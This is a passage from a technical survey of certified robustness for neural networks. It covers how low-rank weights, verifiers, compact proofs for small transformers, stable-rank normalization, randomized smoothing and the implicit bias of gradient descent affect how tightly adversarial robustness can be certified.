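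Low rank could help here, because neurons that switch together need fewer splits. In the example, assuming the first neuron is on restricts x to [0, 1], which also decides the second neuron, so two cases are enough instead of four. For 100 neurons in a layer of rank 2, at most 5,051 cases are possible, though a verifier benefits only if it rules out the others. How much time low rank saves in practice does not follow from this geometric argument.

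### Current verifiers

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the procedure described above. It improves the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, includes the assumptions of each branch in the bound propagation, and adds constraints called cutting planes. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. A component added in 2025 discards parts of the search that contain no counterexamples and tightens the hidden neurons' intervals. Its developers report that this cut running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

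NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT combines bound propagation with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records conflicting assumptions so that the solver can skip other cases containing them. Clause learning could exploit neurons that switch together, since this makes most combinations of neuron states impossible, but it is a general technique and does not require low rank.

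The ranking compares the tools with each other, so it doesn't measure how much of a network they can certify. On each set of problems, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion, so a tool can score 100 by solving every problem or only a few. The rules also limit the total time for a set to six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because in some VGG16 problems only a single pixel can change, while in others all 150,528 input values can.

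Training methods and problem selection also make it hard to draw conclusions about ordinary networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a problem set with two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, which have about 70,000 parameters each and accuracies of 60% and 62%. The team used adversarial training for both and added a small interval-bound term to the loss of one. Verifiers have 100 seconds per image to prove robustness at a radius of 1/255. For each network, the team removed images for which an attack succeeded or which a basic CROWN-like method could verify, then kept 100 of the rest.

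## Networks whose rank is only approximately low

Training almost never produces a weight matrix of exactly low rank. Matrices measured to have low effective rank, such as those in the last layers of AlexNet, have a few large singular values and many small ones. Some of the small ones remain from the random initial weights, which weight decay removes only slowly at common settings. Without weight decay, training may never remove them.

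A certificate also has to account for the small singular values. Splitting a layer into a low-rank main part and a residual shows how much they loosen the certificate.

### A rank-one layer with a small residual

Let W = uvᵀ + E be a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, where u and v are unit vectors in random directions and E has independent Gaussian entries and a spectral norm of 0.05. The numbers for this example come from direct calculation, not from published measurements.

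The spectral norm of W lies between 0.95 and 1.05, because a residual can change it by at most the residual's own spectral norm. If the residual is random noise, the change is only about 0.1%.

Interval bounds depend on the row sums of absolute weights. The entries of u and v have an average absolute value of about 0.0252, so the average row sum for the main part is 1,000 · 0.0252² ≈ 0.64. The entries of E have a standard deviation of 0.05/(2√1000) ≈ 0.00079 and an average absolute value of 0.00063, so the average row sum for the residual is 0.63. Bounding the two parts separately therefore doubles the interval, from 0.64 to 1.27. IBP on the whole matrix gives 0.95, which is 50% more than for the main part alone. This is less than 1.27 because the two parts of an entry partly cancel when they have opposite signs.

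The residual has little effect on typical outputs because its contributions mostly cancel. A sum of 1,000 terms with random signs is about √1000 ≈ 32 times as large as one term, while a worst-case bound adds the absolute values of all 1,000 terms. For an input along v, the main part's output has length 1 and the residual's output has length 0.025.

This difference grows with width. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, a Gaussian residual of spectral norm ε has an average row sum of about 0.4·ε√n. This equals the rank-one part's average row sum when ε ≈ 1.6/√n, which is 5% for 1,000 neurons and 1.6% for 10,000. A main part with more large singular values has larger row sums. With ten singular values equal to 1, its average row sum is about 2.5, and the same residual widens the interval by at most a quarter.

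The stable rank of W is 1.6, so W still has low effective rank. But stacking such layers increases the slack. The table gives slack factors for linear layers of this kind whose main parts are aligned. The ten-layer interval values are numerical estimates.

| Bound | One layer | Two layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Linear bound propagation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
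| IBP on whole matrices | 1 | 1.6 | about 4 |
| IBP on the two parts separately | 1.3 | 2.9 | about 65 |

Without the residuals, every entry would be 1, since IBP is exact for aligned layers of rank one.

Linear bound propagation has no slack here, as in any linear network. With ReLUs, the residual can leave more neurons undecided. Suppose the layer has no biases and the input is 10v. If E were zero, every neuron would be decided up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.4. With the residual, about 16% of the neurons are undecided at a radius of 0.1. These are the neurons whose entries in u are closest to zero. Their pre-activations are small, but the residual makes the absolute values of their incoming weights sum to at least about 0.6.

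### Short proofs for small transformers

The same problem occurs in trained networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove the accuracy of small transformers with as little computation as possible. Their proofs bound average accuracy over all inputs rather than the effect of a perturbation, but like Lipschitz and interval certificates, they need a worst-case bound for any part of the network that is not computed exactly.

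Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer, a width of 32 and no biases. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run every network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

The matrix of attention scores has the low-rank structure. It has one row for each possible last integer in the sequence and one column for each integer that the network can attend to. Its largest singular value was about 7,800 and its second largest about 13. The rows are nearly identical, and within each row the scores rise steadily with the integer attended to. Each integer therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and the network then copies the integer it attends to most.

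This explanation lets a proof replace the score matrix with a rank-one or similarly simple approximation and bound the remainder. The table gives the average accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove with different strategies.

| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check combinations of up to three different integers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
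| Also assume the worst about the smaller integers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also approximate the attention scores by low rank | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Also approximate the direct path by low rank | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Also avoid multiplying out the residuals | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The direct path carries the last integer to the output without attention. Its contribution is small, but a proof still has to bound it.

The low-rank approximations save no operations at this size. They would help in larger networks, where multiplying out the score matrix takes on the order of v²d operations for v possible integers and width d, while finding its leading singular values takes only on the order of vd². But the total number of operations still includes a v²d term from the part of the network that copies integers, and Gross and colleagues could not reduce that term.

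Small effects can greatly weaken a proven bound even when they hardly matter in practice. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Without showing that such a part is harmless, a short proof has to allow for the part's worst-case values.

### How the residual bounds grow

The score matrix is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the leading singular components from each and looked at the product of what was left. For the proof, the important quantity is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this residual, because it limits how far the residual can favour one integer over another. For one of the networks, they compared the actual value with several upper bounds:

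| How the difference is bounded | Value | Slack factor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 1 |
| Add absolute values at the last multiplication only | 7.94 | 4.3 |
| Spectral norm of the product | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| Frobenius norm of the product | 17 | 9 |
| Product of the four spectral norms | 43 | 23 |
| Add absolute values at every multiplication | 97 | 52 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | about 1,500 |

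The main part separates the scores of neighbouring integers by about 7 on the same scale. The actual residual is too small to reverse the order of any two integers. A residual of 10.7 could swap neighbours, one of 43 could swap integers up to six apart, and one of 2,732 could swap any pair.

Adding absolute values once gives a better bound than the spectral norm, since the matrices are small and the proof depends only on a difference within one row. Repeating the method at every multiplication gives a worse bound than the product of spectral norms, as in the example with 1,000 neurons. The Frobenius norms give a much worse bound because the residual factors are not low-rank. Across all the networks, the Frobenius norm of each factor was 2.6 to 2.9 times its spectral norm on average, and these ratios multiply to about 57 over the four factors.

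The entries of the residual factors look close to Gaussian. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random values, the largest difference was about 1.3, compared with 1.85 for the trained residual. The trained value is still far below the bounds computed from the separate factors. Multiplying the matrices shows that the errors do not compound, but the short proof is meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that future work could estimate the typical effect of the noise in these cases instead of guaranteeing a worst-case bound.

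### Closeness to rank one and tightness

Gross and colleagues also measured closeness to low rank and tightness on the same trained networks, which few of the results on certificates allow one to compare. For each of the 151 transformers, they plotted the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy against the ratio of the first two singular values of the score matrix. Networks closer to rank one had tighter bounds. The clearest trend was for the strategy that bounds the residual by its singular values:

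proved accuracy / true accuracy ≈ 0.44 + 0.00020·(σ₁/σ₂).

The singular value ratio averaged 620, with a standard deviation of 130. As the ratio increases from 490 to 750 (one standard deviation below the average to one above), the prediction rises from about 0.54 to 0.59. The trend explains 41% of the variation between networks.

This supports the idea that low rank helps a certificate designed to use it, but the evidence is limited because all the networks were very close to rank one and solved the same simple task. The experiment also doesn't show whether the layer-norm product or IBP would be tighter, since neither method separates a main part from the residual.

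Later work uses these proofs mainly to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a network and an explanation of how it works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. For a certificate, the explanation has to include the low-rank structure, and the proof still has to bound whatever the explanation leaves out.

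### Training with a fixed low rank

One can also impose low rank during training, usually to save memory and computation. A common method is to write each weight matrix as a product UVᵀ of two narrow matrices and train only those. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* that low-rank training can make networks easier to attack.

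Savostianova and colleagues tracked each layer's condition number, which for a low-rank matrix is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. When they trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the condition numbers grew moderately with ordinary training but far more with three low-rank methods. They argue that the remaining singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. The layer-norm product grows if the largest singular values do, but a condition number can also rise because the smallest nonzero singular value shrinks, which leaves the product unchanged.

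The remedy is to write each layer as USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is a small square matrix. After each step, the method moves any singular value of S outside a narrow band back to the edge of the band. With a tolerance τ, this keeps the condition number at or below 1 + τ. For τ = 0.1 and a typical singular value of 1, the band runs from about 0.95 to 1.05.

The table gives accuracy under attack for LeNet5 on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, and for the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.006.

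| Training | Parameters removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 93.3% | 46.4% |
| Orthonormal layers, Cayley method | 0% | 95.0% | 45.1% |
| Orthonormal layers, projection method | 0% | 62.6% | 41.2% |
| Plain low rank | 50% | 90.9% | 38.6% |
| Low rank with τ = 0.1 | 50% | 96.7% | 52.1% |
| Plain low rank | 80% | 86.9% | 32.3% |
| Low rank with τ = 0.1 | 80% | 94.8% | 37.6% |

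Plain low-rank training with half the parameters lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by only about one percentage point, so most of the accuracy lost under attack comes from greater sensitivity to perturbations. When the network kept half its parameters, controlling the singular values more than recovered the accuracy lost under attack. With 80% of the parameters removed, it still helped, but the best setting on CIFAR-10, τ = 0, reached only 42.4% accuracy under attack, below ordinary training.

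A good condition number isn't enough by itself to make a network robust. Both full-rank orthonormal methods keep every condition number at 1, yet one of them did much worse than ordinary training. The attack was also weak, taking a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, so true robustness may be lower in every row. Savostianova and colleagues did not compute certificates for these networks.

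The product of the layers' condition numbers bounds how much a network can amplify a relative change in its input. For a low-rank layer, this bound is guaranteed only when the layer's input has no component in the directions that the layer maps to zero. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) has condition number 1 because it has only one nonzero singular value, but changing its input from (0.001, 1) to (0.002, 1), a change of 0.1%, doubles the output.

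Equal nonzero singular values don't make the product of layer norms exact unless the layers have full rank or are aligned. Suppose two layers with 1,000 inputs and outputs each have 100 singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. If their singular directions are random, the norm of the layers' product is about 0.6, so the slack factor is about 1.7.

### Lowering the stable rank

In *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) keep the small singular values but scale them down. Their method divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, keeps the leading component uvᵀ, and multiplies the remainder E by √(r − 1)/‖E‖_F, which gives the matrix a stable rank of r. If the stable rank is already r or less, the method leaves E unchanged.

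Sanyal and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, in the Frobenius norm, that reaches the target stable rank without altering the largest singular value. For example, setting one singular value of the 3-by-3 identity to zero lowers its stable rank from 3 to 2 and changes the matrix by 1. Scaling two singular values to 0.71 instead reaches the same stable rank with a change of only 0.41.

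In the example of the rank-one layer with noise, lowering the stable rank from 1.6 to 1.1 multiplies the residual by 0.4. The average row sum of the residual's absolute entries falls from 0.63 to 0.25. The IBP slack for two aligned layers falls from 1.6 to 1.1, while the product of the layer norms stays at 1.

A lower stable rank also makes a linear layer less sensitive to random noise. If Gaussian noise is as large in every coordinate as the whole input x, the expected squared change in the output, divided by the squared output, is

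‖W‖_F²‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖² ≥ ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂² = stable rank of W.

The bound holds with equality when x lies along the direction that W amplifies most. The bound describes the average effect of noise, while a certificate depends on the worst perturbation.

Sanyal and colleagues found that combining a lower stable rank with spectral normalization made a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 less sensitive to noise than spectral normalization alone, and accuracy rose from 71.5% to about 73%. They also lowered the stable rank in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This reduced the discriminator's observed slopes between real and generated images, but at the strictest setting the discriminator could no longer distinguish the two.

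The product of spectral norms is the same with and without the stable-rank step, so lower observed slopes mean a larger ratio between the certificate and those slopes. The observed slopes are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, which may not have fallen as much. If the Lipschitz constant did fall, this certificate became looser.

The classifiers were also far from rank one. Sanyal and colleagues capped the stable rank at 30% or 50% of a layer's smaller dimension, which allows a stable rank of up to 300 or 500 in a 1,000-by-1,000 layer.

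### Low rank in the data

The inputs can have low rank even when the weights do not. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use this to improve randomized smoothing, a method that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the top class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the choice cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

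(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ. In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The method doesn't propagate bounds through the layers, so the residuals in the weight matrices don't add up.

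More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognize the image. Awasthi and colleagues therefore project each colour channel of a CIFAR image, which has 1,024 pixels, onto its 200 leading principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. This keeps most of the image but removes most of the noise. σ can then be √(1024/200) ≈ 2.3 times as large before the remaining noise is as long as it was without the projection. They found a good compromise at about half that factor, where σ is 13% larger than before and the noise that reaches the network is half as long.

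When at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images were certified at a radius of 1, smoothing with a projection had about 65% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with about 50% for the earlier method, adversarially trained smoothing without a projection. The earlier method was better at very small radii because the projection discards some useful detail.

Ordinary training doesn't perform this projection. A gradient step changes the first layer of a fully connected network only along combinations of the training inputs, so any initial weights in other directions remain until weight decay shrinks them. Multiplying the trained first layer by the projection would remove these weights and could not increase the layer's spectral norm, but it would slightly change the network's output on real images with components outside the chosen subspace.

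For ℓ∞ perturbations, the subspace's orientation matters as well as its dimension. Awasthi and colleagues convert a Euclidean radius into an ℓ∞ radius by dividing it by a conversion factor, the largest Euclidean length that the projection can give to a vector with entries between −1 and 1. For a 200-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space, this factor can be anywhere from about 14 to 32. It is 32 whenever the subspace contains the image in which all pixels are equal, and the low dimension then doesn't improve the conversion. They instead certify robustness to perturbations of the image's cosine frequencies, where a uniform image has only one nonzero coordinate, and search for low-dimensional subspaces with a small conversion factor.

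## Maximum margin in the weights and distance to the decision boundary in the inputs

An exact certificate can prove robustness only up to the input margin, the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Gradient descent on the logistic loss instead favours a large parameter margin, the smallest correct-class score after scaling the weights to unit norm. For a linear classifier without a bias, the parameter margin equals the smallest input margin in the training set, but the ReLU network with the largest parameter margin can have the smallest input margins.

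### Growing weights leave the radius unchanged

Under the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the scores, the Lipschitz constant and the product of the layer norms by cᵏ. With four layers and c = 10, all three grow 10,000-fold. The certified radius is a score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant or by the product of the layer norms, which bounds it, so the radius stays the same.

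Interval and linear bounds behave the same way. Every interval in layer i is multiplied by cⁱ, so no neuron changes from decided to undecided, and the slopes in linear bound propagation stay the same because they depend only on the ratio of l to u. With biases, the radius also stays the same if the biases of layer i are multiplied by cⁱ.

Growing weights therefore don't by themselves loosen a certificate. For example, Khromov and Singh measured a growing product of layer norms during training, but the certified radius didn't necessarily shrink, because the scores may have grown in proportion. Only a change in the direction of the weight vector can change the radius or the slack.

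### The certificate that training maximizes

The parameter margin is itself a certified radius, up to a constant. Take a network with k layers, one output and no biases, and let P be the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If qₙ is the correct-class score of training point n, the decision there survives every perturbation shorter than qₙ/P. The squared norm of all the weights θ is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

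‖θ‖² = ‖W₁‖_F² + ⋯ + ‖Wₖ‖_F² ≥ k·P^(2/k),

with equality exactly when all layers have the same norm. Therefore

parameter margin = minₙ qₙ / ‖θ‖ᵏ ≤ k^(−k/2) · minₙ qₙ / P.

The right-hand side is a constant times the smallest radius that P certifies on the training set. Shifting scale from one layer to another changes neither the function nor P, so any network can be rescaled this way until the two sides are equal. Maximizing the parameter margin is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest radius certified by the product of Frobenius norms.

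The two sides are also equal at every KKT point of the margin problem, and gradient flow converges in direction to such a point. Taking the inner product of the KKT condition for layer i with Wᵢ gives ‖Wᵢ‖_F² = Σₙλₙ, which is the same for all layers. Counting biases as weights makes P larger, so the certificate is still valid but looser.

Gradient flow is therefore biased toward certifiable networks, but only as measured by a very crude certificate. In a deep linear classifier the crudeness doesn't matter, because the slack factor tends to 1 and the classifier with the largest input margin also has the best certificate. With ReLUs, the slack differs from network to network, so this need not hold.

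This problem already occurs in the earlier example with two positive inputs of length 1 at an angle of 100°. The network with a single neuron has a parameter margin of 0.32 and a certified radius of 0.64, and its score reaches zero at that distance. The network with one neuron per input has a parameter margin of 0.25 and a certified radius of 0.5, but its score reaches zero only at distance 1.

### Small perturbations despite large margins

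Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that this can happen to every network that satisfies the margin conditions. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, so a typical coordinate has size around 1. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the theorem requires

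m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Exactly orthogonal inputs satisfy this for m up to about d/3. For random inputs, p is of order √d·log d, so m can be at most of order √d/log d. Each class must also contain at least a fixed fraction of the points.

Under these assumptions, there is a single vector z of length at most a constant times √(d/m) that works for every training point at every KKT point. Subtracting z from the positive points and adding it to the negative ones changes their predicted class. If m is proportional to d and p is bounded, the length of z doesn't grow with d, although the inputs have length √d. For random inputs, the length of z is of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

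A much more robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per training point, with a negative bias chosen so that its pre-activation is 1 at that point and at most −1 at all the others. If no inner product between two different training points exceeds d/2, changing the predicted class of a training point takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

The proof uses the form of the weights at a KKT point. If a neuron's outgoing weight is positive, its incoming weight vector is a sum of positive-class inputs minus a sum of negative-class inputs, each input having a nonnegative coefficient. If the outgoing weight is negative, the signs are reversed. Let s be the sum of all positive-class inputs minus the sum of all negative-class inputs. Moving a positive point along −s then lowers the pre-activations of neurons with positive outgoing weights and raises those of neurons with negative outgoing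 weights. The inner products between different inputs are too small to reverse this, because they add up to at most mp, which the assumption keeps below d/3, while each input's inner product with itself is d.

If some neurons in the second group are off at the starting point, raising their pre-activations has no effect at first. Vardi and colleagues show that these pre-activations can't be far below zero, so a short first step brings them up to zero and a second step lowers the score from 1 to −1. The second step can be short because these neurons must be strong enough to give every negative training point its score. Since s has length about √(md) and the required multiple is of order 1/m, the whole perturbation has length of order √(d/m).

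In the experiments, the same kind of perturbation worked on far larger training sets than the theorem covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random classes (about 31,600 inputs for d = 1,000) until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. They counted a training point as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the smallest, and at least 92% of the points were. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the class of every point on the margin. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

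The theorem covers only the training points, which are few in high dimension. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs. The data form k Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one class, with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² points, enough to include some from every cluster. Every KKT point then classifies new inputs well, but one fixed perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the predicted class of nearly all of them. Again, a network with one neuron per cluster is accurate, and only perturbations longer than √d/8 change its predictions.

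A linear classifier shows why the number of clusters matters. To give all k centres a score of about 1, its weight vector must sum k nearly orthogonal components, each of length 1/√d. Its slope is therefore about √(k/d), and the boundary lies about √(d/k) from each centre. Near any input, the robust network is sensitive to only one of these components, but Frei and colleagues prove that KKT networks, although nonlinear, remain sensitive to all k.

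The theorems' assumptions are restrictive in finite dimensions. With exactly orthogonal centres and noise of standard deviation 1/√d per coordinate, 10,000 dimensions allow at most 26 clusters. With a standard deviation of 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. The bounds also contain unspecified constants, so the theorems describe how robustness scales but don't predict the radius for a particular image dataset.

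### The best certificate on the least robust network

Both results can be true because the certificate that training maximizes is far looser on some networks than on others. For example, a dataset could have 100 inputs in 100 dimensions, each 10 times a different unit coordinate vector, with half in each class. Any two inputs are about 14.1 apart, so no classifier can have input margins above 7.07 at every point. Vardi and colleagues compare two networks that give every point a correct-class score of 1. Both have one neuron per point, but only one network has biases, all equal to −1. The table, whose figures are calculated directly, adds a third network with one neuron per class, whose incoming weights point along the sum of that class's inputs.

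| Network | Rank of first layer | Total squared weight | Radius from Frobenius norms | Radius from layer-norm product | Distance to score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with biases | 100 | 204 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 |
| One neuron per point, no biases | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The third column and the radii from Frobenius norms both use balanced weights and include the biases. These radii rank the networks in the opposite order to their true robustness. They are about 500 times too small for the first network and 1.4 times too small for the third.

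The third network, with one neuron per class, has the largest parameter margin of all two-layer ReLU networks without biases on these data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the neurons with positive outgoing weights give the positive points an average score of at most √2·Σ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖. This sum must therefore be at least 0.71, and the same holds for the negative class. The third network attains both limits. It also has the lowest rank and an exact layer-norm product, so here a preference for small norms and low rank leads to a tight certificate with a small radius.

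A different optimizer would not necessarily help. The layer-norm product equals the global Lipschitz constant for all three networks, but it gives the first network the smallest radius. That network has a Lipschitz constant of 2 because all its neurons are on together far from the data. Close to a training point, only one neuron is on and the slope is 0.2, so a local certificate can prove the full radius of 5. No certificate can prove a radius greater than 1 for the third network.

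The conflict disappears when each class has only one input, as in the earlier example ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), because the decision boundary is then halfway between the inputs. The loss of robustness comes from putting many separate groups of inputs into the same class.

### Averaged features in finite training

KKT points describe the limit of training, which gradient descent can take extremely long to approach. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead studies gradient descent over a finite number of steps, starting from small weights and keeping the outgoing weights fixed. The data form k clusters with orthogonal centres of length √d. The paper proves that every neuron's incoming weights approach a multiple of the sum of one class's centres, as in the third network of the table. Perturbations of order √(d/k) then change the predicted class of nearly every input.

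The proof requires the dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰, or roughly ten billion for ten clusters. In the experiments, however, the weights also became averages when there were ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and trained a small ReLU network on top of a pretrained image network. Each neuron again lined up about equally with all the original classes in its merged class.

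If each training input is instead labelled with its cluster, gradient descent learns one centre per neuron. Summing the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible order. Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits the cluster labels perfectly but is as fragile as the averaged one, so the robustness here depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent as well as on the labels.

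They also trained ResNet18 from scratch on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with all ten labels resisted attacks better than networks trained with two. This agrees with the theory and suggests that coarse classes make ordinary networks less robust. It is not direct evidence of averaging inside ResNet18, because the networks with ten labels also had more information about the data.

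### An activation that favours separate neurons

Changing the activation can have a similar effect without additional labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the output of a ReLU neuron with

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between w and x. A neuron that points between several cluster centres therefore responds less to each of them.

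A short calculation shows how this changes the network with the largest parameter margin. Suppose a class has K orthogonal centres of length 1, and the sum of |aₖ|‖wₖ‖ over its neurons is R. If all of R goes into one neuron along the average direction, each centre gets a score of R·K^(−p/2). If R is split evenly among K neurons, one per centre, each centre gets a score of R/K. The single neuron therefore gives higher scores when p is below 2, and separate neurons do when p is above 2. With K = 10, separate neurons give 0.1R, while the single neuron gives 0.32R for p = 1 and 0.03R for p = 3.

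Min and Vidal reach a similar conclusion by studying how small neurons change direction early in training. With p = 1, a neuron close to the average direction stays close to it. With p of at least 3, it gets no closer to the average, and a neuron near a single centre stays near that centre. In their 2024 paper, they only conjecture that training ends at the robust network, and support this with simulations for ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions.

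*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the conjecture for every p above 2. The proof assumes a squared loss, small balanced initial weights, the same number of training inputs in each cluster, and sufficiently tight clusters. The resulting network withstands perturbations up to nearly √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Min and Vidal also show that every classifier misclassifies a substantial share of the inputs when perturbations can be as large as 0.71.

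For the averaged ReLU network with K clusters, the critical radius is about 1/√K, or 0.22 for 20 clusters. In simulations with 20 clusters, Min and Vidal also tried a four-layer ReLU network, a network with tanh activations and a linear classifier, but none came close to the robust solution. The negative theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, but more depth did not solve the problem on these data.

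The evidence on real data is weaker. When Min and Vidal trained networks to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, larger p made them more resistant to attacks, although the neurons did not learn individual digits. Here too, the more robust network's matrix of hidden activations had a much higher stable rank than the ordinary ReLU network's.

The new activation makes a global certificate harder to obtain because its slope grows like ‖x‖^(p−1). For p above 1, the network generally has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the certificate has to be limited to a bounded region. The more recent *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its certificate on clusters in the internal features of a pretrained network. To cover changes to the image itself, any such certificate also needs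 a bound on how far the pretrained layers can move those features in response.

### Directions outside the data

The sensitive directions discussed so far lie in the span of the training inputs. Now suppose that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Without weight decay, the components of the first-layer weights in the ℓ directions orthogonal to this subspace keep their random initial values.

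Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate the resulting sensitivity. They train only the first layer of a network with m hidden neurons, whose initial weights have variance 1/d, and fix the outgoing weights at ±1/√m. At an input in the subspace where k neurons are on, the slope perpendicular to the subspace is at least

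√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are on and 90% of the directions lie outside the subspace, this is about 0.47. With a score of 10, a linear estimate puts the decision boundary at most about 21 away, while an input in 10,000 dimensions with coordinates of size 1 has length 100. Moving in these directions doesn't bring the input any closer to data from the other class.

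A large slope alone doesn't prove that the class changes, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore also construct a perturbation that provably changes the class. With the same proportion of unused directions, the perturbation's length is at most about 48 times the score if a quarter of all neurons are on and have outgoing weights that oppose the decision. The proof requires many more unused directions than neurons. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, ten neurons require several thousand unused directions.

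Real images only approximately satisfy the assumption. In MNIST, 86 of 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do. The other directions account for the remaining 10%, so training has some influence over them, whereas under the theorem it has none.

This fragility comes from the components of the initial weights that lie outside the subspace, not from the averaging of clusters. At a KKT point, the incoming weights are combinations of training inputs, so they have no such components. The bias toward large margins would eventually remove the sensitivity, because the trained weights grow while the initial components stay fixed. But scores grow only logarithmically with training time, so ordinary training stops long before then. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights or a sufficiently strong ℓ2 penalty make the network more robust in directions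 outside the subspace.

This sensitivity is part of the true Lipschitz constant, so a tighter bound wouldn't remove it.

### Lower limits for small networks

In the cluster examples, a robust network exists but training doesn't find it. For some data and network sizes, there may be no smooth network that fits the data. In 2020, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random points on the unit sphere with random classes has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). If the conjecture is true, keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with n requires about one neuron per training point, although about n/d neurons are enough to fit the data. They proved a weaker bound of order √(d/k) for n ≥ d, and a version of the conjecture that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a quantity computed from the weights.

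Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, prove the conjectured dependence on n and k when the weights are bounded. If the vector of outgoing weights has length at most A and each neuron's incoming weights have length at most B, then with high probability every such network that fits the points well satisfies

L(f) ≥ (c / (AB)) · √(n/k)

for some constant c. The argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. Functions in a class with low complexity can separate two random sets of points only if they change quickly between them.

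A and B are in the denominator of this lower bound, so a preference for small weights makes it larger. Small weights also limit the Lipschitz constant to at most AB√k, so if they are too small, no network in the class can fit the points.

The bound describes how the Lipschitz constant grows better than it estimates the constant's actual value. The constant factor in Husain and Balle's general theorem is about 0.007, so with A = B = 1 and 10,000 training points per neuron, the lower bound is still below 1. Two points of opposite classes on the unit sphere with scores 1 and −1 are enough to force a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

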